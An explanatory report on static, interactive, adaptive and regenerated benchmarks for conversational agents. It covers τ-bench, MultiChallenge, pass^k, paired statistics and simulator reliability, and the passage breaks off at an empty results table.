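# Dynamic and static benchmarks for conversational agents, and what multi-task conversations reveal

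## What makes a conversational benchmark static or dynamic

A conversational agent is a computer system that pursues a user's goals through dialogue, such as changing a flight booking or answering questions about a bill. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce the next piece of text. Many can also use software tools to look things up or carry out orders. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare systems.

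In a static benchmark, the designers set the inputs in advance, every agent receives the same ones, and the agent's replies do not affect them. Researchers call a benchmark dynamic when something in it changes, but they apply the label to several quite different designs. An argument for one of these designs often does not support another, so it helps to identify what changes in a given benchmark and when.

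### The parts of a benchmark

Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe the usual design of benchmarks for customer-service agents. The designers pick a domain, such as an airline, and write a policy that the agent must follow. They supply tools and a database of customers and reservations, then write and store a set of tasks, called the task bank. Each task describes what the user wants, how the agent should behave, and the initial state of the database. In one example, a user wants to modify a reservation, asks about adding travel insurance, then decides to cancel and asks about the refund. The agent should request the user ID, explain that a modification cannot include new insurance, ask why the user is cancelling, and give the correct refund terms. A benchmark that tests only conversation can omit the tools and the database.

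The user's side of the dialogue also has to come from somewhere, either a list of pre-written messages, a person, or a user simulator, which is a program (usually another language model with instructions) that plays the user. The policy, the tool results and the conversation so far must all fit into the agent's context window, the most text a model can take as input at once, counted in word pieces called tokens. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn* that when a conversation no longer fits, developers have to cut or summarise the text, or store it elsewhere and retrieve it.

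The last part is scoring. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct outcome. Where no such record exists, designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge a separate marking scheme for each conversation to bring its grades closer to those of human graders. When Anthropic compared eleven judge models with hand-assigned scores on 40 transcripts for its testing tool Bloom, the rank correlation was 0.86 for the best judge and 0.23 for the worst. Forty transcripts is a small sample, but the gap is wide enough that two teams with different judges could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

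### Four things that can change

*LivingArena* (2026) lists several different things as dynamic: questions about events that have not happened yet, exams written by a language model, searches for the hardest settings of an adjustable test, and a coding contest that recalibrates its scores from the systems taking part. Apart from the contest, which changes the scoring scale but not the problems, nearly everything else that researchers call dynamic changes the user's next message, the choice of the next test, the items generated for a run, or the task bank between versions.

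In an interactive test, later messages depend on the agent's earlier replies or actions. Li and colleagues formally define a static test as a stored list of pairs, each containing the conversation so far, h, and a target answer, y. In an interactive test, the next input is drawn from a probability distribution P(· | h, r), where r is the agent's latest reply. A different reply can therefore lead to a different conversation, and the score covers the whole exchange. By this definition, a test can have many turns and still be static. MT-Bench, an early benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, is the standard example because the user's second message stays the same however the agent answers the first. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises such pre-written messages for producing shallow and unnatural conversations.

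A stricter kind of static benchmark fixes the assistant's earlier turns as well as the user's. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken dialogue, supplies the entire conversation history and grades only the reply to the final message, so every agent receives the same input. In MT-Bench, the user's words are also fixed, but the agent's own first answer is part of its input on the second turn, so the full input differs slightly from agent to agent.

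An adaptive test changes something else, namely which question or case comes next. The cleanest version comes from educational testing, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models, with single questions and no conversation. They give each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability θ then answers correctly with probability

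p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

After every answer, the procedure re-estimates θ and picks the unused question with the largest value of a²p(1 − p), which measures how much the answer would make the estimate more precise. For a given a, that value peaks at p = ½, when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability, so a weak model gets easier questions than a strong one. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, this gave steadier scores than random sampling, and better predictions of how models would rank on a related test, with a fiftieth of the questions. The experiments covered models still in training, so it is unclear how well the method would work on finished agents. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) also points out that the procedure selects from a fixed bank, so it is limited by the questions already there.

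Adaptive tests also exist for conversation, though their methods are less refined. Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, built a program that forms hypotheses about an agent's weaknesses, holds a conversation to probe each one, and uses a judge's score to set the difficulty of the next conversation. Difficulty runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. Under their formula, a perfect first score raises it to about 7.9, which counts as hard, and the lowest possible score lowers it to about 3.1, which counts as easy.

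That program also writes its tests as it goes. Generating items for each run is a separate kind of change from adaptation, and Bloom does only the first. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions, and Bloom generates new scenarios on each run and plays them out in parallel with a simulated user. A judge then scores the transcripts. To keep results comparable, Anthropic asks researchers to cite every figure with its seed, which is the configuration file that defines the behaviour and the settings. Using a model to write the items does not by itself make a test dynamic. Levi and Kadar's *IntellAgent* (2025) builds a graph of a company's policies and samples combinations of them to create tasks, and Koren and colleagues used it to produce banks of 95 or 100 tasks. Once someone saves such a bank and gives it to every agent, its items are as fixed as hand-written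 ones.

Finally, the maintainers can change the task bank between versions. They usually do this to counter contamination, where test items or their answers appear in a model's training data, or saturation, where leading systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. White and colleagues' *LiveBench* (2024) draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news. Its maintainers replace about one-sixth of the questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on state-of-the-art claims, so the bank turns over in roughly half a year. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) renews its bank in rounds, with people writing items that current models get wrong. Maintainers also revise tasks to fix errors. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added new domains and corrected wrong or ambiguous tasks in the old ones.

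### Several tasks in one conversation

Whether a benchmark is static or dynamic doesn't determine how many tasks each conversation contains. The survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that real conversations often contain several tasks, in sequence or mixed together. This report uses "multi-task conversation" to mean one with several unrelated tasks open at the same time. Interleaving means switching between those tasks, so that messages from one separate the messages of another. To measure how interleaving affects an agent, researchers need an isolated control, in which the agent does the same task with no other tasks or distractions.

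A benchmark can interleave tasks without being interactive, though the two are easy to confuse because the best-known multi-task test does both. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes that test, the LTM Benchmark, in which some of the interleaved tasks follow a script and others change in response to the agent. A designer could script all of them and have a static multi-task test. Conversely, most interactive tests give the agent one task at a time. The line between one task and several is a little unclear, since a customer who wants to return one item and exchange another has arguably brought two tasks, but both belong to the same call and the same order.

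The table places six benchmarks on the four kinds of change and on this further choice.

| Benchmark | Next message depends on the agent | Next test depends on results | Items generated for the run | Task bank changes between versions | Several unrelated tasks open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge, Gosai and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| *LiveBench* | No | No | No | Yes, monthly | No |
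| τ-bench, Yao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, occasional revisions | No |
| LTM Benchmark, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues | For some tasks | No | Yes, from a seed | Planned | Yes |
| Bloom, Anthropic | Yes, by default | No | Yes | No stored bank | No |
| Agent-Testing Agent, Komoravolu and Mrini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No stored bank | No |

LiveBench and τ-bench both count as dynamic, but in different ways, so a criticism of one may not apply to the other. Models tested on LiveBench in the same month answer the same questions, so within that month it is a static test. In τ-bench, agents can start from the same task, but their conversations may differ by the second message.

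### How common each design is

The best available count suggests that interactive benchmarks have spread quickly without replacing static ones. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark for language models between January 2022 and August 2026. The share with interactive designs rose from 9.5% in January–August 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026, while the share with a fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.0%. Papers with both features rose from 7.8% to 25.1%.

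About nine in ten of the 2026 papers with an interactive design also had a fixed collection. Designers have mostly kept the stored task bank and let the conversation, or the agent's actions, unfold from it, as τ-bench does. Wang therefore warns against treating "static" and "interactive" as successive eras. The share of papers with a fixed collection and no interaction fell from roughly 88% to 70%, though their number grew from about 1,500 to about 4,000 because the field grew so fast. Generating scored items at run time is still uncommon, up only from 6.7% to 7.5% of papers. Wang did not record two of the four kinds of change, adaptive choice of tests and changes between versions.

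The figures deserve some caution because a language model did most of the reading. A simple classifier ranked about 1.15 million papers by title, abstract and subject category and passed on roughly the top 15% from each month. The language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then screened the abstracts, read the full text of the remaining papers and labelled each one on seven fields, including the evaluation setup. Wang checked a random sample of 100 included papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but nobody measured the accuracy of the seven labels. Spot checks had already found cases in which the model missed an interactive design.

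The main trend probably holds despite this. Wang calculates that if 5% of the interaction labels in each period were wrong, in the direction that most weakened the trend, the interaction share would still have risen by almost nine percentage points. The shares of fixed collections and run-time generation each changed by less than one point, and far smaller errors could erase or reverse those changes. The interaction label also covers more than conversation. It applies to any test in which feedback depends on what the system does, such as one where a coding agent revises a web page after a browser check. The study also counts proposed benchmarks regardless of use, so one that nobody used counts as much as one that every laboratory reports.

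### Three questions that divide the field

If most interactive tests use a fixed task bank, the current disagreements are about what else to keep fixed, and they involve three questions.

Researchers differ on what a benchmark score should predict. They call a test valid when it measures what its designers say it measures, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they stand for can lead to poorly supported scientific claims. Hofmann and colleagues use a modest standard, which is whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same ability. Others want to predict how well an agent will do when it has to seek out missing information. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles whose solutions depend on hidden facts. Every model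 scored zero when it couldn't ask questions, but the best solved 30.4% when allowed up to 20 turns of questions and guesses. The zero is partly a result of the design, because the designers kept only puzzles that needed interaction, but it does show that a one-message version of this test would have missed every difference between the models.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents must face identical inputs. Gosai and colleagues argue that they should, at least for a fair and reproducible comparison. They reject playing recorded user messages in sequence, because once an agent's first reply departs from the script, the user's next message may no longer make sense. The drawback of their own method is that an agent continues from replies it did not write and never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Interactive tests avoid this drawback, but their scores reflect both the agent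 and the simulated user it talked to, as *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) stresses. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that making a simulator give one chosen agent more favourable feedback shifted agents' scores and ranks, and that none of the four existing suites for checking simulators detected the bias. Yao and colleagues take a middle course by fixing the task and the starting database but letting the dialogue vary. They repeat each task to see how often the agent succeeds every time.

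*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) draws on human–computer interaction research to argue that studies with real participants are more realistic but cost more, and it asks researchers who choose a cheaper method to justify it. Human evaluation can also be much slower. Komoravolu and Mrini's program finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while the same exercise with ten human annotators took days. Trials with real users also cover only the situations that happen to come up. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software built by AI agents, suggests using evaluators in order of rising fidelity and cost, from a rough model through simulators to the real system. A conversational version might begin with fixed transcripts, move on to simulated users and finish with people. This would save money only to the extent that results from the cheaper stages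 predict results from the more expensive ones.

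## The case for static benchmarks

Defenders of static benchmarks usually argue first that static tests make differences in score easier to explain. If two agents receive exactly the same text and only one answers correctly, the difference comes from the agents or from chance. In a live conversation the score also depends on the user, who may have been clearer with one agent than with the other. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Hy-MultiTurn*, when they studied the failures of a large Chinese chatbot. They identified six recurring kinds of failure and wrote new dialogues, each built around one kind. They didn't use the real conversations as a test because nobody can control or reproduce raw logs, and a single failure often has several causes. In one dialogue the user mentions cat hair on the couch, talks about other things for more than 40 turns, and then asks for flowers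 for the home. An answer that includes lilies, which are toxic to cats, scores zero. The designers fix the correct answer and the scoring before they add the irrelevant turns, then check that these turns neither change the answer nor reveal it.

People can also audit fixed items, and audits find many faults. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of simple questions, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had 251 groups of questions left after checking that people could solve them, then discarded 115 of those for ambiguity, wrong reference answers or similar faults. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reviewed every task in MultiChallenge, Scale AI's test of prewritten conversations, a year after its release and revised 54 of the 273. If careful designers make this many mistakes, a program that writes new items for every run probably makes them too. Its developers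 can check a sample of its output, but they will rarely check every item behind a particular score.

Static tests are also easier to repeat. A researcher can add a new agent next year without rerunning the old ones. An interactive test needs the same simulated user each time, which is hard to guarantee because companies retire models. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final evaluation, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A user simulator built on the older model would have changed without anyone editing the benchmark. Static tests that use an LLM judge have a milder version of this problem. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded identical replies with three different judges and found that a model's score moved by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking hardly changed. But a new judge can re-grade stored replies, whereas a new simulator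 requires rerunning the conversations. Static runs are also cheap, since the agent writes one reply per item and no second model plays the user.

### What shared items add to a comparison

The statistical argument is that telling two agents apart takes far fewer items when both are tested on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set that the designers could have written. Scores would vary somewhat from sample to sample, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. A lead of about two standard errors is unlikely to be luck.

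Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 200 items. Both succeed on 116, both fail on 50, only A succeeds on 24, and only B succeeds on 10. A scores 70% and B 63%, so A leads by 7 points. The standard error of that lead can be found by scoring each item +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is 14/200 = 0.07, and the variance is 34/200 − 0.07² = 0.165. The standard error is √(0.165/200), or about 2.9 points, so A leads by 2.4 standard errors.

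Suppose each agent took its own 200 items and got the same scores. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the difference becomes √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.37)/200), or about 4.7 points. The 7-point lead is then only 1.5 standard errors. Each agent would need roughly 540 items of its own to match the precision of the 200 shared ones.

The saving comes from the agents' agreement about which items are hard. In general,

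Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov, is large when both tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In the example it is 0.139, and 0.210 + 0.233 − 2 × 0.139 = 0.165. With separate items it is zero. The example is only slightly generous. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to one model's own p(1 − p), where p is its score. By that rule the standard error here would be about 3.2 points, and A would still lead by more than two of them.

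An interactive test with a fixed task bank, such as τ-bench, keeps part of this advantage because both agents attempt the same tasks. But the conversations also vary by chance. The simulated user may volunteer a detail in one run and not in another, so success depends less on the task and the two agents' results are less correlated. If this extra noise halved the covariance and left the scores unchanged, the standard error would rise to 3.9 points and A's lead would no longer be convincing.

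| Design | Standard error of A's 7-point lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Same 200 items, same inputs | 2.9 points | 1.4 to 12.6 |
| Same 200 tasks, with conversational noise that halves the covariance (illustrative) | 3.9 points | −0.6 to 14.6 |
| Separate sets of 200 items | 4.7 points | −2.2 to 16.2 |

If each agent gets its own draw of fresh tasks, their scores can't be paired task by task. Sida Wang likens this to comparing scores on this year's exam with scores on last year's, where a higher score may only mean that the exam was easier. Giving every agent the same fresh batch avoids the problem, but a later agent is comparable only if someone runs it on that batch too.

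Identical inputs don't remove all the noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Sida Wang finds that in paired comparisons this run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Interactive tests can average over repeated runs too, so their disadvantage against static tests is largely their expense.

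All these formulas assume that items are independent, but conversational benchmarks often break that assumption because they include several questions about one dialogue or several tasks made from one template. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Xu and colleagues made 1,471 of their tasks from 517 seed prompts, so treating those tasks as independent would probably overstate the precision there too.

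### Conversations written in advance

Static tests can cover much of what makes conversation difficult. MultiChallenge gives a model a conversation history of up to ten turns, averaging about 1,200 words, and grades one reply. In an example from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, a user looking for a restaurant in Chicago mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A judge model then answers one yes-or-no question about whether any of the recipes contains nuts. With questions like this, judge models agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when they read the conversation and gave a verdict without one.

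The best score at the test's launch in January 2025 was 41.4%. By April 2026, Muse Spark had reached 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, and newer models have appeared since. The revised tasks and a new judge account for an unknown part of this rise. Every item belongs to a category, so readers can also see where models fail. In the March 2026 update from Gupta and Siegel, the best model scored 82% on recalling details about the user, but no model scored above 57.5% on returning to an earlier version of a document and editing it.

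Scale AI puts an interval around each score and counts one model as better than another only if their intervals don't overlap, which leaves those three models tied for first. Some of the intervals are suspiciously narrow, so this rule is less cautious than it looks. The leaderboard from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues lists one model at 60.6% ± 0.4. With 273 conversations, the choice of conversations alone should contribute several points of uncertainty, so the interval can only reflect variation between runs on these particular conversations, not how the model would do on 273 new ones. The ranking rule also ignores an advantage of static benchmarks. Because every model answers the same questions, models can be compared question by question, which is more precise than checking whether their intervals overlap.

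Newer tests of this kind are harder. Xu and colleagues spread up to three checkable requirements, such as using a keyword a set number of times, across four to ten user turns, and pass a reply only if it meets them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks. The number of requirements and the number of turns were set independently, so the effect of each could be examined. With three requirements, most models' pass rates were about a third of what they were with one, while conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns. Ye and colleagues use conversations of up to 76 turns. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies.

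Static benchmarks can also test very long prompts by planting facts in them. The simplest version, called needle-in-a-haystack, hides one fact in a long unrelated text and asks the model to find it. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) is a public leaderboard built from harder tests of this kind, with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. These tests can show that an agent can retrieve something from a very long record. They are weaker evidence about conversation, where the user may revise a fact several times and never say which version counts.

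### Continuing a history someone else wrote

The main limit of these tests, as already noted for Audio MultiChallenge, is that the agent under test did not write the assistant's earlier replies. For each MultiChallenge conversation, a program picked one of six models from 2024 to play the assistant, and human editors then revised the result. This complicates the 50 conversations that test whether an agent stays consistent with its own earlier statements. In one, the assistant in the history tells the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user later says that all that's left is to choose a book, and the agent under test should object. But that agent never gave the instruction, and might have explained the setup differently. The item usefully measures whether the agent checks the transcript, but this is a slightly different skill from standing by its own advice.

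A borrowed history can bias scores in either direction. A weak agent benefits if a stronger model wrote its earlier turns, because it starts from competent work. A careful agent may score lower than it should. If it habitually repeats important details back to the user, such as the nut allergy, it would make the later request easier for itself in a real conversation, but its score here doesn't reflect that habit.

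The borrowed history may also be more familiar to some agents than to others. In the part of ComplexIF that covers tone, audience and similar instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages, the assistant's earlier turns and the marking criteria. The designers kept only tasks that it could solve, and it was one of the three judges. It came first, and it may be the best model at these tasks, but this result can't establish that. MultiChallenge has the opposite bias, since its designers kept only conversations on which at least three of the six original models failed. Scale AI accepts that this may make comparisons between those six and other models unfair.

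Prewritten tests also cover only the failures their designers chose to write about. Ye and colleagues checked 1,354 problem conversations that they had set aside, and only 47.5% matched one of their six kinds of failure. Most of the rest involved invented facts, tool failures, gaps in specialist knowledge or problems with refusals. Some of these would fit into a fixed test, but a tool failure that develops over several actions is much harder to write down in advance.

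### Reliability on fixed questions

*Humanity's First Exam* is good evidence that static tests, as well as interactive ones, can reveal an agent that works on one occasion and fails on the next. It has 544 fixed prompts in 136 families, each made up of one simple question and three close variants, for example with different names or a rearranged image. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every prompt from 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and got at least one answer right in every family. When they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in total, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

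The calculation uses pass^k, a measure from τ-bench of the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, pass^4 is the share of four-answer sets that contain no mistake, or C(c,4)/C(6,4). One wrong answer in six gives 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four prompts, so a single wrong answer out of 24 can lower it from 100% to 33%. This severity suits a task that an agent has to get right every time.

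At 97% accuracy, sixteen independent answers would all be correct only about 61% of the time. The leading models achieved this 85.8% of the time, so their errors must cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from prompts where its answers varied. Repeating a prompt exposes inconsistent answers, while testing close variants helps expose consistent failures. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few failures. Kelly and colleagues could see this only because every model received the same four prompts.

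The benchmark includes only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the 85.8% does not show how often models err on everyday questions. Most of the mistakes involved images. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images, so the overall figure probably understates the reliability of a conversational agent that handles only text.

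No equivalent figure exists for people, because nobody asked the human raters to repeat the questions or try the variants. Individual raters solved 90.8% of the original questions in one attempt without tools, which is below the best models. The test also consists entirely of single messages, so it can show that an agent occasionally miscounts or misreads something simple, but not whether the agent would notice the mistake two turns later or build the rest of the conversation on it.

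## The case for tests that respond to the agent

The argument for interactive tests starts from how people talk to agents. It has four premises:

1. Users reveal what they want gradually, and sometimes only when asked.
2. The agent's replies shape what the user says and does next.
3. Early errors carry forward into the rest of the conversation.
4. A fixed transcript cannot show whether an agent asks for missing information, recovers from a mistake or misleads the user.

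If these premises are true, a static test leaves out part of an agent's job, however carefully its designers write it. The premises are easier to judge using a real test, and τ-bench is the obvious choice because Sierra reports that Anthropic and other developers have used it to measure their progress.

### How τ-bench works

For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction that is given only to the simulated user. It specifies the user's name, request, some preferences and often a mood. GPT-4 simulated the user in the original version.

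The agent has the company's written policy and a set of tools, such as tools for looking up an order or exchanging delivered items. The retail version has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The airline version has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read or change the database only through its tools, and the user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Some tools enforce policy rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many free bags a silver member flying economy may check.

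At each step the agent either writes to the user or calls one tool. The conversation ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal, and the agent may take at most 30 actions. A program then gives a score of 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the agent's messages include whatever information the task requires, such as a refund amount. Otherwise the score is 0. The agent's wording and the number of look-ups don't affect the score.

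This scoring works only if each instruction leads to exactly one outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, the designers ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one model may have biased the tasks. An agent can also get a full score without following the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

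### One retail task from request to score

In one task, the simulated user, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from the same order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he will take one with no backlight. The policy allows only one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items to be exchanged before making it.

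Rossi begins by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent, GPT-4o, asks for his email address to confirm his identity. He declines and gives his name and postcode, which the policy also accepts. When GPT-4o asks what he wants to exchange, he starts with the keyboard. GPT-4o looks up the order and the shop's keyboards, finds that his preferred model is out of stock, and offers two alternatives. Rossi picks the one without a backlight and confirms. GPT-4o makes the exchange, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

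Rossi then brings up the thermostat. GPT-4o finds a suitable one and gets his approval, but the tool rejects the exchange because the order no longer counts as delivered. GPT-4o doesn't connect the rejection with its own earlier action, and transfers Rossi to a human with a note saying that the order's status is still "delivered". The score is 0 because the database should contain one request covering both items, but the request covers only the keyboard.

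Rossi's case also illustrates Gosai and colleagues' objection to scripted user messages. If a better agent had asked about the second item before exchanging the first, Rossi's next scripted message would still have been his approval of the keyboard.

### Objections to the premises

Not every user reveals information gradually. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label users' behaviour in 1,000 real English dialogues with chatbots. In 22.6% of them, the user departed from clear, cooperative requests, most often by leaving something out. The rest were straightforward by that count, though vague requests may be more common in customer service, since customers rarely know which details a company needs.

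Designers can also script a vague user. Yang and colleagues did so in a benchmark of 1,638 samples, and none of the 19 models tested passed more than 40% of them, so scripted conversations can be hard. But a scripted user can't answer an unexpected question. The benchmark's checks require that the agent can infer every value it needs from the messages so far, which means an agent can in principle pass without asking anything.

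There is good evidence that an agent's replies shape the rest of a conversation, although some of it is partly built into the test design. In *Dynamic benchmarking framework for LLM-based conversational data capture* (Aluffi, Zietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, filled in a 20-field loan application by talking to a simulated applicant. When applicants were vague and the agent was told not to ask follow-up questions, it got the whole form right in none of 20 runs. When it could ask, it got 12 of 20 right. Some improvement was almost certain, because the simulated applicants were instructed to clarify anything the agent asked about directly. With only 20 runs, the uncertainty around that success rate is also wide, from roughly 39% to 78%. The more informative result is that even when the agent could ask, it never completed the form in six of the 20 runs. A transcript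 that already contained the clarifications would have hidden this.

Few people deny that early errors carry forward, but critics complain that this makes scores less informative. GPT-4o identified Rossi and found the right keyboard and thermostat, yet it scored the same as an agent that did nothing. Separate short questions would have given it credit for each step. Defenders of τ-bench can answer that Rossi still doesn't have his thermostat, and that researchers can read the log to see what went wrong. Yao and colleagues did this for 36 of GPT-4o's retail failures. In 20 cases the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the user wrong or incomplete information, in nine it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in seven it dealt with only part of the request. But reading logs takes time, and the score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

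Static tests can examine any single decision that their designers anticipate, so the claim about fixed transcripts is too strong. For example, a designer could end a transcript just after Rossi mentions the keyboard and grade whether the agent asks about the other item. But static tests can't show whether the agent's own question gets a useful answer, or what the user does after receiving bad information.

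In another τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a medium-brightness lamp for a dimmer one. GPT-4o offers two lamps as matches, but one of them is also medium brightness. The simulated user picks that one, and GPT-4o orders it. A static test could catch the faulty list, but only an interactive test shows a customer acting on it. The simulated user is partly to blame, though, because a careful customer might have noticed the mistake. How to interpret such a failure therefore depends partly on how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

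### How often an agent succeeds every time

Kelly and colleagues applied pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts, to fixed questions. Yao and colleagues devised it for conversations, which differ from run to run because the simulated user words things differently. For an agent that succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

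Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain no failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 21%, although the agent succeeds 75% of the time. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average. Observed success rates vary by chance around the true rate, and taking the fourth power raises the estimate more when the observed rate is too high than it lowers it when the rate is too low.

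Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, estimated as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). In the same example, pass@4 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any choice of four must include a success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the one that works. A customer whose flight the agent has wrongly cancelled can't pick a different attempt, so pass^k fits customer service better.

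In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o, solved about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks on a single attempt. Its retail pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every retail task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. For example, the retail figures would fit if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved the rest about half the time.

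Yao and colleagues also removed the written policy to see how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33% to 11%, but its retail score fell only from 61% to 57%. At least for that model, the retail tasks mostly tested common sense and careful use of tools rather than the ability to follow unfamiliar rules.

### When the user can act too

In the original τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the user has tools too. The simulated user is a customer with a faulty phone, who can check its status bar, switch off airplane mode and use 28 other phone functions. The agent can reach only the company's records, so it has to find out what the phone is doing and talk the user through the repair. Some repairs require both the user and the agent to act. For example, the agent may have to enable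 roaming on the account before the phone can connect abroad.

Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act on a shared world and each sees only part of it. Here a single reward depends on whether the problem ends up fixed.

The designers wrote small faults, each with code to create it, code to repair it and code to check the result. A program combined these into 2,285 tasks, and the designers chose 114 of them. For each task, the program confirmed that the listed repairs worked and that the problem remained until the last repair was made. At the end of a conversation, the test checks the state of the world directly, for instance whether the phone has service.

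To separate reasoning from communication, the designers also ran the tasks with no user. The agent received a written ticket and controlled the phone itself. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding a user, which probably explains most of it. But the ticket also stated the criteria for success, so clearer information may also have helped. Communication wasn't the only problem. With a user present, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, and working alone helped less on these tasks.

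Annotators found that the simulated user made mistakes in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, but only 16% of telecom ones, where it had the phone tools. The likely reason is that the simulator gets the phone's state from the software, so it has less to make up. Mistakes serious enough to make a task impossible occurred in 6 of 50 retail conversations and 3 of 50 telecom ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

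Such mistakes distort pass^k the most. If every retail conversation had an independent 12% chance of a fatal simulator error, a perfect agent would score 88% on single attempts but only 36% on pass^8. In practice the errors probably cluster on certain tasks, which would reduce the distortion. Even so, a low pass^k doesn't necessarily mean the agent is unreliable.

### Near-perfect scores in 2026

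The telecom tasks were hard for the models of early 2025, but by early 2026 the leading models had nearly solved them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 98.9% for GPT-5.4 and 98.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of published results, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 98.0% for GPT-5.5.

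| Agent | Published | Telecom tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
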